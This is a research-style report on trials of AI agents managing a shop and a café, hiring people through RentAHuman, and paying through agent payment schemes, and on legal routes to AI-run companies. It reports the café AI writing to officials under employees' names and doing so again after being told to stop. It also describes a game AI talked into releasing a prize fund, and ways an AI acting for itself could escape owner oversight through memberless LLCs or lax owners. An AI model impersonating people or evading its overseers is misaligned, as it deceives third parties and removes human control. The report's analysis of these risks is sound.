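The clerk whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while he and his colleagues do the physical work. When Luna tells him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores it because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, he called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about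 time off.

The clerk's decision to stay on the sales floor was probably good for the shop, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about remote employers. Luna has cameras, but it relies on the clerk to judge which of its instructions are worth following, and it can't easily distinguish sensible disobedience from laziness.

In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Months earlier it had written an attendance policy, given the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but it then lost track of the policy and took no further action. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that the staff handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. Luna made its recommendation after Andon Labs asked it to search for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed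 the decision and carried it out.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Andon Labs' managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But they also intervened when it forgot a policy, which is neither illegal nor unethical, and their question made the expected answer fairly obvious. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs admitted that "we had to remind her to act", though it had been unsure that current models would dismiss anyone at all.

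Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna was lenient and forgetful, whereas people usually fear that AI managers will be ruthless. A business can survive one clerk who is always late, but a factory would be harder to run this way because one worker who keeps missing the start of a shift can hold up a whole line.

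The dismissal also depended on authority that Luna didn't have. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop, guarantees their pay and doesn't let anyone's livelihood depend on the AI's judgement alone. If an AI without such an owner told a worker not to come back, the worker might reasonably ask on whose authority it was acting.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Mona, the AI in charge, reportedly ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, and human baristas made the coffee.

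Much of the setup went well. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged an internet connection, advertised jobs on LinkedIn and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It interviewed applicants by phone and made them offers. Fortune (2026) reported that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. This was an achievement for an AI manager, although the workplace's legal employer was a company.

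Mona handled the daily ordering badly. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

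Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. The same limit caused Luna to lose its handbook. The eggs and tomatoes have a different cause, since a record of past orders would not have shown that the café had no stove. A buyer without such information about the workplace can order goods that match their specification but are useless there.

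Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that some of these mistakes burdened outsiders. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent it back, though Mona eventually got the permit. Willison (2026) argued that a person should approve any message that affects people who haven't agreed to take part. This is a good ethical argument, and the rule also makes commercial sense, because a supplier who keeps getting emergency emails may raise its prices or stop answering.

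Mona could submit the police form without a human because it didn't require BankID, the digital identity that most Swedes use to sign official documents. When it needed help from the alcohol licensing office, it wrote under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Those employees became front people without knowing it. An AI can't ask unwitting front people to keep quiet, and they have good reason to complain if they find out.

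In May, AP (2026) reported that the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. At the rate it had been spending, it would have run out of money in about nine days, or somewhat later if most of the spending was on setting up. But it was still open in November, so somebody had evidently put in more money. By then it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI's computing cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

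### Printed mugs, proteins and acquired firms

AI systems have also ordered goods made to their own designs, on a small scale. In the second phase of the office shop, an AI called Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise and ordered them with images that customers chose. Many of its products made a decent profit, and its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo. Luna designed a smiley face for Andon Market's shirts and mugs, though some of the faces came out as plain circles.

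These orders are the easiest kind of manufacturing to buy. A printing firm can use the same machine for its next customer, so there is little risk of hold-up on either side. A person can easily see whether the logo came out right, but the AI needs someone with a camera to inspect each delivery. Clothius could make money much more easily on tungsten cubes with logos after Andon Labs stopped buying etching as a service, bought a laser etching machine and did the work itself.

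In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein using the contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% lower than with the best earlier method. Ginkgo's staff still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

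This is much closer than any shop experiment could be to Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which an AI emails orders to commercial laboratories. It suggests that a model can learn a good deal from a remote laboratory, as long as the laboratory can turn the model's requests into standard steps and measure the results automatically. But GPT-5 didn't have to find a laboratory, pay it or persuade it to accept an unknown customer, because the two companies had arranged all of that beforehand. The protein was also a harmless one that laboratories use for testing, so nobody had a reason to refuse the work.

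Buying an existing business avoids the difficulty of finding customers, because it already has them. The startup Skyfall AI has bought three firms and put an AI called Steve-001 in charge of them. One has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another is still 3% below its level when it was bought, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). These figures don't measure profit, and a small firm can double its revenue with a few new orders or a large advertising budget. Still, the 127.7% increase is better than anything the shop or the café has achieved, and it makes acquisition look more promising than starting from nothing. Skyfall had to buy the firms itself because a buyer must be a legal person, and Steve-001 isn't one.

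### The people behind each trial

The amount of human support differs less between the trials than their results do.

| Trial | Who signed | Who paid | Legal employer | Who rescued it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Nobody outside the project; Andon Labs supplied the goods | The experimenters | Andon Labs, for restocking | Staff who corrected its false memories |
| Office shop, second phase | A human approved each purchase | The experimenters, and customers who paid in advance | Andon Labs, for most restocking | Colleagues who stopped the onion deal and the $10 wage |
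| Andon Market | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, which reminded it of its own rules |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs took the lease; Mona arranged electricity and suppliers | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Baristas, and whoever added money |
| Protein experiments | OpenAI and Ginkgo | The two companies | Ginkgo, for laboratory staff | Ginkgo's staff, who prepared chemicals and loaded machines |

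An AI acting for itself would have to replace every entry. It could pay its own bills only if its business made money, and among Andon Labs' businesses only the vending machines have done so. It could pay a front person to sign documents. An employer is harder to replace, since somebody has to run payroll, pay taxes and answer to inspectors. Andon Labs supplies and maintains even Luna's payroll and payment tools, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

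The rescues in the last column may decline fastest. Many involved a fact the AI had forgotten or a law it hadn't thought of, and better models should need less help with both.

### Curious customers and patient owners

Some of the sales came from people who wanted to see an AI run a business. Euronews (2026) spoke to a student who came to the café to see what an AI manager was like, and such visitors may never return. The café's takings are consistent with this. They were around $200 a day in its first month, whereas fewer than ten purchases at, say, $10 each would bring in less than $100. On the day IEEE Spectrum interviewed the clerk at Andon Market, two customers came in during the first hour of his shift. Neither bought anything, but both took free pins and stickers.

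However, the experiment also drives away sales. The Star reported that the founders left out price tags at Andon Market so that customers would have to talk to Luna. SFGate's reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, though an owner who cared only about profit would have let the clerk sell it. Luna first replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

None of the trials gave a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison. A human newcomer selling random paperbacks and candles, with rent of $7,500 a month, might well have lost money too. The losses are therefore better evidence that a shop like this can't earn enough to pay for an AI, two clerks and the rent than that an AI manages a shop worse than a person would, for which they are weak evidence.

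Some of the failures clearly belong to older models. The blue blazer and the invented payment account came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later reports contain nothing quite so strange. The forgotten handbook and the repeated orders came from Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luna was still on Sonnet 4.6 in August, when Anthropic already had the much stronger Claude Fable 5. Newer models keep track of stock through a simulated year, so their memory would probably be good enough for a café. In September Andon Labs said that its shop and café were both still losing money but got noticeably better as models improved, and that it expected them to become profitable eventually (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

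The shortage of customers seems less specific to older models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the same problem in December with the online businesses it started for Make Me a Million-Bench. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs. People are unlikely to order a funeral programme out of curiosity about AI, so those sales probably reflect real demand.

Patient owners have kept the less successful businesses open. The café would probably have closed by early summer on its original budget alone. Andon Labs can treat the losses as a research expense, and it doesn't need either business to break even. In September it began offering other people the platform behind these trials, called Pion, which gives an AI access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of neglected AI-run businesses could cause more accidents,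 and wants strong automatic monitoring in place first. Most of Pion's customers will want a profit, so they will probably close a failing business much sooner than Andon Labs would, and they will have less reason to read the logs of a profitable one.

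## AI agents on open job and payment markets

AI agents are AI systems that can send messages and spend money. On public job sites and payment networks, they deal with strangers, and nobody arranges the conditions in advance the way Andon Labs did for its shops. These markets therefore give some idea of what people will do for a software customer and how many such customers exist.

### Hiring a stranger through software

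RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical and online tasks. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), a developer first connects an agent to the site. The agent can then search a directory of people by location, skill and hourly rate. It either messages a suitable person or posts a public advertisement, called a bounty, and picks from the applicants. The site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can touch it during the job. The worker uploads proof, usually a photo with a time or location stamp, and the agent checks it and releases the money.

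Escrow shows a worker that an unknown customer has the money, but the customer still decides whether the work was good enough. An agent that can't visit the site has to judge the work from what the worker sends, so customers ask for a lot of evidence. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks that were visible on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. About 37% required a photo, 31% proof of the worker's identity, and 19% work or evidence on several occasions.

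In March an agent called Klawfman hired Karim Alvarez, a content creator, for $270 to free a lobster and film the release. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that the agent couldn't see photos or video, so its operators had to tell it that the clip of the release itself was missing. Klawfman later wrote that the money had left escrow. Alvarez complained that he had not been paid for two days of work, and the operators suggested that the site might be at fault. An agent that could watch video would have needed less help, but it would still have had no good way to settle the payment dispute.

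### Half a million workers and 303 advertisements

RentAHuman attracted workers much faster than jobs. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements in February. In March, Becher counted 590,000 workers and 11,300 bounties, or about 50 workers for each job.

Even that ratio probably makes the site look better than it was. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found only 303. Each listing states how many workers are needed, and some social media campaigns had places for 500. The listings had 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of bounties shown on the homepage. The "11,000 job ads" were therefore most likely places in a few hundred advertisements, many of them for tiny online tasks such as following an account.

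The number of registered workers also overstates how many were active. The site had 539,000 at about that time, but the 303 listings had received 50,953 applications. Even if every application came from a different person, fewer than one in ten registered workers had applied to any of these listings. Signing up was free, and many people presumably did so out of curiosity.

Reece Rogers, a reporter at WIRED, tried to get work there and earned nothing in two days. He cut his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a taxi, and when he arrived the flyers weren't ready. An agent called Adi offered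 him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every job he tried was advertising for AI startups.

The number of completed jobs is hard to establish. Tani told Becher in March that it was above 5,500, which would be fewer than one job for every hundred registered workers. The public listings suggest less activity. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 marked as completed, but 35 of those showed no workers, so customers can evidently close a listing without hiring anyone. By the end of May, customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare examined. Neither study had data on private bookings or payments, so Tani's figure could still be right.

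RentAHuman's early income may have come mostly from its workers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, Liteplo puts the site's recurring revenue after two weeks at $20,000 a month. The company takes a cut of each job, but the recurring charge Becher describes is the $9.99 a month that workers pay for a verified account. About 2,000 of these subscriptions would account for the whole $20,000.

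RentAHuman's growth slowed sharply after the spring. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* gives more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and by early December RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised 787,000 profiles, an increase of about 1% in roughly five months. Rival sites did far worse. YeckehZaare found that Human Pages went from one listing in May to none in August, and GoHireHumans went from none to four.

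Plenty of people will offer to work for software, and the median job in February paid only $25. Agents with money and useful work to offer are scarce. An AI that earned a good income would easily get applications for simple errands, but the site's figures don't show how many of its workers could repair a pump or would turn up every morning for a year.

### Who posts the jobs

In October Liteplo said that people who manage or use agents post most of the jobs, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). The job platform relies on users to declare whether they are human.

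Two independent counts give very different shares for agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings (33%) had arrived through connections meant for software, but the site labelled none of them as coming from an AI. In May, 72 of 779 tasks (9%) had labels identifying the customer as an agent or bot. Those 72 tasks were posted under 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of them. The same name also appeared on 13 tasks labelled human.

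Neither count measures how many agents acted on their own. A person can write an advertisement and send it through a software connection, and an agent can fill in the ordinary web form. Nobody has published a reliable count of jobs that an agent thought of, posted and paid for without a person involved. Given Liteplo's description, such jobs are probably a small minority.

Some jobs that appear to come from an AI are really a person's idea. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler posted a job as an artwork and paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The best example of a job that an AI did initiate is a beer delivery described by Semafor. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. The agent identified the need and found the worker itself, although it was acting for the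 convention's organisers.

An AI can hire people without a special website. The AIs that ran Andon Market and the Stockholm café found staff through ordinary job advertisements, and those workers had regular jobs with a company. RentAHuman mainly removes the interview and the continuing relationship, which makes it convenient for a single errand but less suitable for work that needs training or trust.

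RentAHuman has been moving towards larger projects. Its Y Combinator profile mentions collecting data for AI and robotics firms, including filming household chores to train robots, and an "AI-managed laundromat". Laundromat customers already do much of the work and the machines take payment, so an AI manager would mostly handle cleaning, repairs and complaints. The profile describes the laundromat as an operational experiment and gives no sales or profit figures. The company has a team of three, so the laundromat presumably also depends on people outside the company for repairs.

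### Whose money the agents spend

An agent also needs some way to pay. RentAHuman uses ordinary card and bank transfers, according to its payment page. The Iranian lawyer writing in JURIST could register as a worker, but the site told him that bounties weren't available in his country. So a market built for software customers is still subject to the banking system's national restrictions.

Several companies have designed payment schemes for agents. In 2025 the card networks Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. The agent can pay a shop without access to the real number. The money still belongs to the cardholder, who can dispute a purchase or cancel the token.

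Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly a way to prove that a user authorised a purchase. If the user is present, they digitally sign the exact basket and price. If not, they sign instructions beforehand, for instance to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $200 each. A shop can check the signature before it accepts the order, and if something goes wrong, the signed record helps to establish whether the user, the agent or the shop made the mistake. AP2 therefore assumes that every agent acts for a user.

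x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, makes no such assumption. It uses an old and rarely used web code, number 402, which means "payment required". An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar), and repeats its request with the payment attached. Once the site has confirmed the payment, it sends the data. The agent needs no card and no account with the seller.

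Of these schemes, x402 would suit an AI acting for itself best, because whoever holds the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. The wallet still needs money, which at present normally comes from the agent's owner. Exchanges that sell stablecoins for ordinary money usually check identity, so an AI would find it easier to earn the coins directly, which it could do by selling to other agents. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, describes a market for this that opened in June, where agents pay each other small sums and build up lasting reputations. But trade between agents brings in new money only if one of them has a customer or owner who supplies it.

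The amounts paid through x402 have been tiny, excluding artificial traffic. The number of payments jumped in October 2025, largely because people were using x402 to buy a new joke cryptocurrency called PING. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk reported that x402 was handling about $28,000 a day, and that the data firm Artemis considered roughly half of the transactions artificial. If half of the money was artificial too, about $14,000 a day was left, or $5 million a year. That would pay about 340 workers $15,000 a year each, if sellers passed all of it on as wages. Volumes may have grown a good deal since March, but from a very low base.

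Most of what sellers offer through x402 is digital, such as data and access to software. This would be less of a limitation for an AI that wanted to run more copies of itself, because it would be buying computing, which is also digital. A machine shop that does not accept stablecoins would be harder to pay, because the AI would need a person or firm to convert the money.

### Truth Terminal's millions

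Truth Terminal, the chatbot that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, is the best-known case of an AI apparently getting rich. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, built it and let it post on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after exchanging messages with it there. That October someone unconnected with the project created a cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on a crude joke in the bot's posts. The bot promoted the coin, and within weeks the total supply was worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the quoted price. People sent GOAT and other coins to the bot's wallet, often hoping it would mention the coins.

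Ayrey controlled the wallet and, at least early on, had a say over what the bot posted. He later set up an organisation to hold its assets. So Truth Terminal was acting for an owner, even though Ayrey encouraged people to see it as independent. If he had refused to pay for the server it asked for, it could have complained to its followers but couldn't have moved the money.

Essentially all of its income came from attention. Andreessen's gift, the free coins and the rise in their price all depended on people finding the bot funny or expecting others to. Nobody paid it for a service, unless promoting a coin counts as advertising. Attention can be worth a lot of money, but a second chatbot with the same act would be less novel, and a thousand would compete for the same audience.

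Freysa, a game from November 2024, gave an AI more direct control of money. Its developers told the AI never to release a prize fund, and players paid a fee for each message in which they tried to persuade it to do so. Most of each fee went into the fund. After 481 failed attempts, one player convinced the AI that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and won about $47,000. The AI had attracted the money by being an interesting target, and was then talked into giving it away, much as the vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom was with its stock. Newer models are harder to fool, but if an AI with its own wallet makes a mistake, no bank can reverse the payment.

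### Taking orders from an app

Many employees besides Amazon's drivers with smart glasses take instructions from software. In its 2025 employer survey, the OECD asked managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about algorithmic management, meaning software that fully or partly automates tasks such as giving instructions, monitoring staff and evaluating them. About 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that draws up shifts for a human manager to approve, so the figures can include firms where people still make the final decisions. More than a quarter of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable when the software made a bad decision.

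Ride-hailing comes closer to an AI employer, because a program assigns each job and drivers rarely deal with a manager. For the 2015 study *Working with Machines*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. Drivers had about 15 seconds to respond to each request and accepted most requests, partly because refusing too many could get them removed from the app. The software was less successful at using higher fares to move drivers around the city. Many drivers ignored the higher fares because they could drop before the drivers arrived.

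Drivers obeyed when the software could withhold something they needed, as Hart and Moore's yacht example predicts. Rogers needed nothing from Adi, so he could ignore its ten messages. Almost everyone a new AI employer contacts on an open market is in the same position as Rogers. The AI would have to provide steady work for months before workers had much to lose by refusing an order.

Workers also learn to manipulate the program. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were raising fares by switching off their apps together for a minute or two, which made the software register a shortage of drivers. In 2020 Bloomberg found that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees close to a pick-up point so that the software would register them as nearby and offer them jobs first. Couriers for the delivery company DoorDash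 organised to refuse any order paying less than $7, hoping the software would respond by offering more.

An AI that could read messages and look through cameras would probably notice a phone in a tree sooner than those programs did. It would have more trouble with the couriers' refusals, which were open and within the rules. These workers were scattered and had never joined a union, but they found each other online and bargained with a program. An AI that employed thousands of people in one city would probably face similar collective bargaining.

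All of these disputes were about pay and access to work. Few couriers ask what is in the bag, and people on RentAHuman don't seem to insist on knowing the purpose of a job either. In Porto, someone walked in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filmed it for €9, although the advertisement gave no reason. The JURIST article imagines an agent paying one stranger to note when a person leaves a building and another to photograph a second address, so that neither realises they are helping a stalker. The Porto job makes it believable that a stranger would take the first of these jobs without being told why, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would take work that looks dangerous or illegal.

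## Legal and identity barriers to an AI owning, contracting and employing

An AI needs enforceable contracts to order a production line, rent a factory or employ permanent staff, because without them it can't recover a deposit or stop a landlord from changing the locks. It doesn't need one for a small job, such as paying a stranger €9 to walk in circles. American law already lets software make binding deals, but it attributes each deal to a person or company, and most identity checks are meant to identify a human behind the company.

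### Deals that no human read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers automated transactions. Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms they agreed. A program and a person can also form a contract if the person is free to refuse and has reason to know that their actions will complete the deal. Under the Colorado version, the Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, the ordinary law for that kind of deal also determines the contract's terms. New York has its own statute, but is also subject to the federal E-SIGN Act, which allows software to form a contract as long as its action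 is legally attributable to whoever the contract binds.

Attribution is fairly simple when the software has an owner. The uniform act calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool, so whatever the program does counts as an act of the person who uses it. If a company tells its AI to buy 500 motors and the AI orders 5,000, the supplier can normally hold the company to the larger order, unless the supplier knew or should have realised that it was a mistake.

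The drafters foresaw software that would learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They didn't provide for software that acts for nobody. If an AI acting for itself orders the motors, a court has no buyer to attribute the order to. The supplier might look for whoever ran or built the AI, and would sometimes succeed. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm on its own.

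The AI itself couldn't sue a supplier that delivered nothing. For small purchases, it can use escrow or buy from sellers with a reputation to protect, but these safeguards help much less with a specialised mould or a three-year lease.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI doesn't need legal personhood to take part in commerce. That is clearly right for an AI acting for an owner, because it can use the owner's legal personhood. For an AI acting for itself, the nearest substitute is a company it controls.

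### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that American law might already allow an AI to own property, make contracts and employ people. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business whose owners are called members. The members write an operating agreement that sets most of the company's rules, and legislatures place few limits on what it can contain.

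Bayern argued that a person could give a program control of an LLC by forming the company, signing an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the program decides, and then withdrawing, which leaves the company with no members. The program would control a legal person without being one. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, often 90 days, but Bayern argued that under some of these laws the operating agreement could override this rule. If it couldn't, two LLCs could each be the other's only member, so both would have an owner but no human would own either.

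Such a company would be much more useful to an AI than a front person, because the company would own the AI's building and the AI would decide how to use it. Mind Matters' *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* (2019) quotes Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, on the rights an algorithm would gain this way, which include owning property, making contracts, having a lawyer and perhaps spending money on political campaigns. The algorithm could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

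LoPucki thought Bayern was largely right and considered the result dangerous. A court can fine or close an algorithm's company, but can't imprison anybody. LoPucki therefore expected such companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is the biggest advantage. He also doubted that states would stop them, because states compete for company registration fees. *Human Indignity* (2018) adds the possibility of a "suicidal corporation", which a parent company would set up to break the law and which would then cease to exist, leaving nobody to sue.

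A court may well refuse to uphold Bayern's company. No court is known to have ruled on such a company, but judges often interpret a statute by its purpose, and a legislature that let business partners write flexible agreements probably did not intend to let software own itself. The closest existing equivalent is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a group governed by rules in blockchain software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that most countries don't recognise these organisations, and that those that do still require human input and registration.

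Bayern's argument, if correct, would solve the problem of ownership, but even a valid company would need a bank account and a tax number to start operating, and the people who issue those ask who is behind it. LoPucki's worry about states competing for fees has proved more immediate, because the state that earns the most from registering companies has drafted a law for companies run by AI.

### Delaware's AI companies

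A June 2026 draft law in Delaware, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose manager is an AI. The draft follows a resolution, reported by Delaware News, that asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI in company management. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

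Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI systems will do business on their own whether or not the law provides for it. They expect this business to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that courts can't reach if the United States offers AI systems no legal form. An AIC would give people harmed by the AI a legal entity to sue and a fund to collect from.

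Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project. As Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes, the plan's public case therefore comes from the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it. The committee that Patibanda-Sanchez would chair would also write the final report on how the trial went. That is a reason to want outside evaluation, though the draft gives the state strong powers and keeps a good deal of control with the owner:

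| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Run the business and sign contracts | The AI manager |
| Start a lawsuit in the company's name | The owner only |
| Retrain or replace the AI | The owner |
| Take out profits | The AI or the owner can decide, but the owner gets the money |
| Close the company | The owner at any time; a court for good cause; the Secretary of State during the trial |

The second row differs from Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's account, in which the company can sue at the AI's direction. Under the draft, an AI in a dispute with a supplier would have to persuade its owner to go to court.

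Each AIC has exactly one owner, which can be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. A company that owns an AIC acts through a human representative. Only organisations can apply to join the trial. If the owner dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves and nobody takes over, the AIC must close, which rules out Bayern's company with no members. However, the draft doesn't explicitly require a human at the end of the chain of owners. An ordinary company could own the AIC, a second company could own the first, and the representative could be someone who just follows instructions.

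The owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts as long as the company has enough capital. Its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold that amount in cash. If the minimum is $200,000, an AIC with $900,000 of assets and $750,000 of debts is $50,000 short, so the owner must add money and could be liable for what the AI does in the meantime. The owner can also be liable for fraud, for deliberate lawbreaking, or for letting the AI act outside the business's stated purpose.

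The draft takes an unusual approach to proving an AI's intent. It presumes that the AI knows anything it can work out from its training and that it intended any consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen. A plaintiff therefore wouldn't have to find evidence in the AI's logs that it decided to cheat. The AI must also keep a signed record of every action it takes, and its owner can read all of these records.

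Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name, its registration number, the limits on liability, the date the test ends and where to complain. This is more than customers and suppliers usually learn about a company. Records that companies submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would limit what the public could learn.

Each test could last 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months. The Secretary of State could suspend a company at once, on grounds as broad as harm to the state's interests, and no court could review the committee's final decision. The applicant must show that it can shut the AI down. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an organisation rather than an individual. Read literally, the draft would prevent an AIC from selling to consumers, and it is unclear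 whether an AIC could hire employees.

The proposal is not law. It has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic, but Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly. It needs the votes of three-fifths of each house's members because it includes a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC. Argentina may move first, as President Javier Milei's government sent its congress a bill in June for "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI, according to The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026).

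An AI with aims of its own would gain little from an AIC if the owner monitored it closely, since the owner could read its records and replace it. The danger comes from inattentive owners. Someone who owned 40 profitable AICs would have little time to read 40 sets of logs, and limited liability gives such an owner less reason to try.

One AI model can run as thousands of copies that start, stop and delegate to each other, so it is often unclear which "AI" made a promise or caused damage. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests solving this with an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Any copy's actions would be attributed to the company and traceable to a particular owner.

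### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have gone in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals, natural features and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature, animals and possibly conscious machines. The legislators were evidently not thinking mainly about AI doing business. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that explicitly ban AI personhood.

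In September, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes furthest. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company.

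That last clause matters more than the ban on personhood because, as Markovic points out, a law that denies personhood to an AI does not deny it to a company that an AI runs. Utah's law would not prevent a Utah company from letting an AI choose its suppliers, sign its contracts and schedule its staff. The Ohio text would forbid the company to make the AI its manager. But a human manager could keep formal authority while approving everything the AI recommends, which would give the AI most of the real authority and make the rule hard to enforce.

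### Where a human has to appear

If the law does not treat an AI as a person, the AI has to find a human to deal with the offices that ask for identification. In the United States, different people check identification at each stage of setting up a business.

| Step | Who checks | What they check | Where a human must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | State filing office | Name, address and a local contact for legal papers; usually not the owners | Somebody signs the form |
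| Getting a tax number | Internal Revenue Service | The name and tax number of whoever controls the company | That person must be a human being |
| Opening a bank account | The bank | Anyone who owns a quarter or more, and one person in control | All of them must be human beings |
| Hiring an employee | The employer | The worker's identity and right to work | The worker, and somebody who examines the documents and signs |

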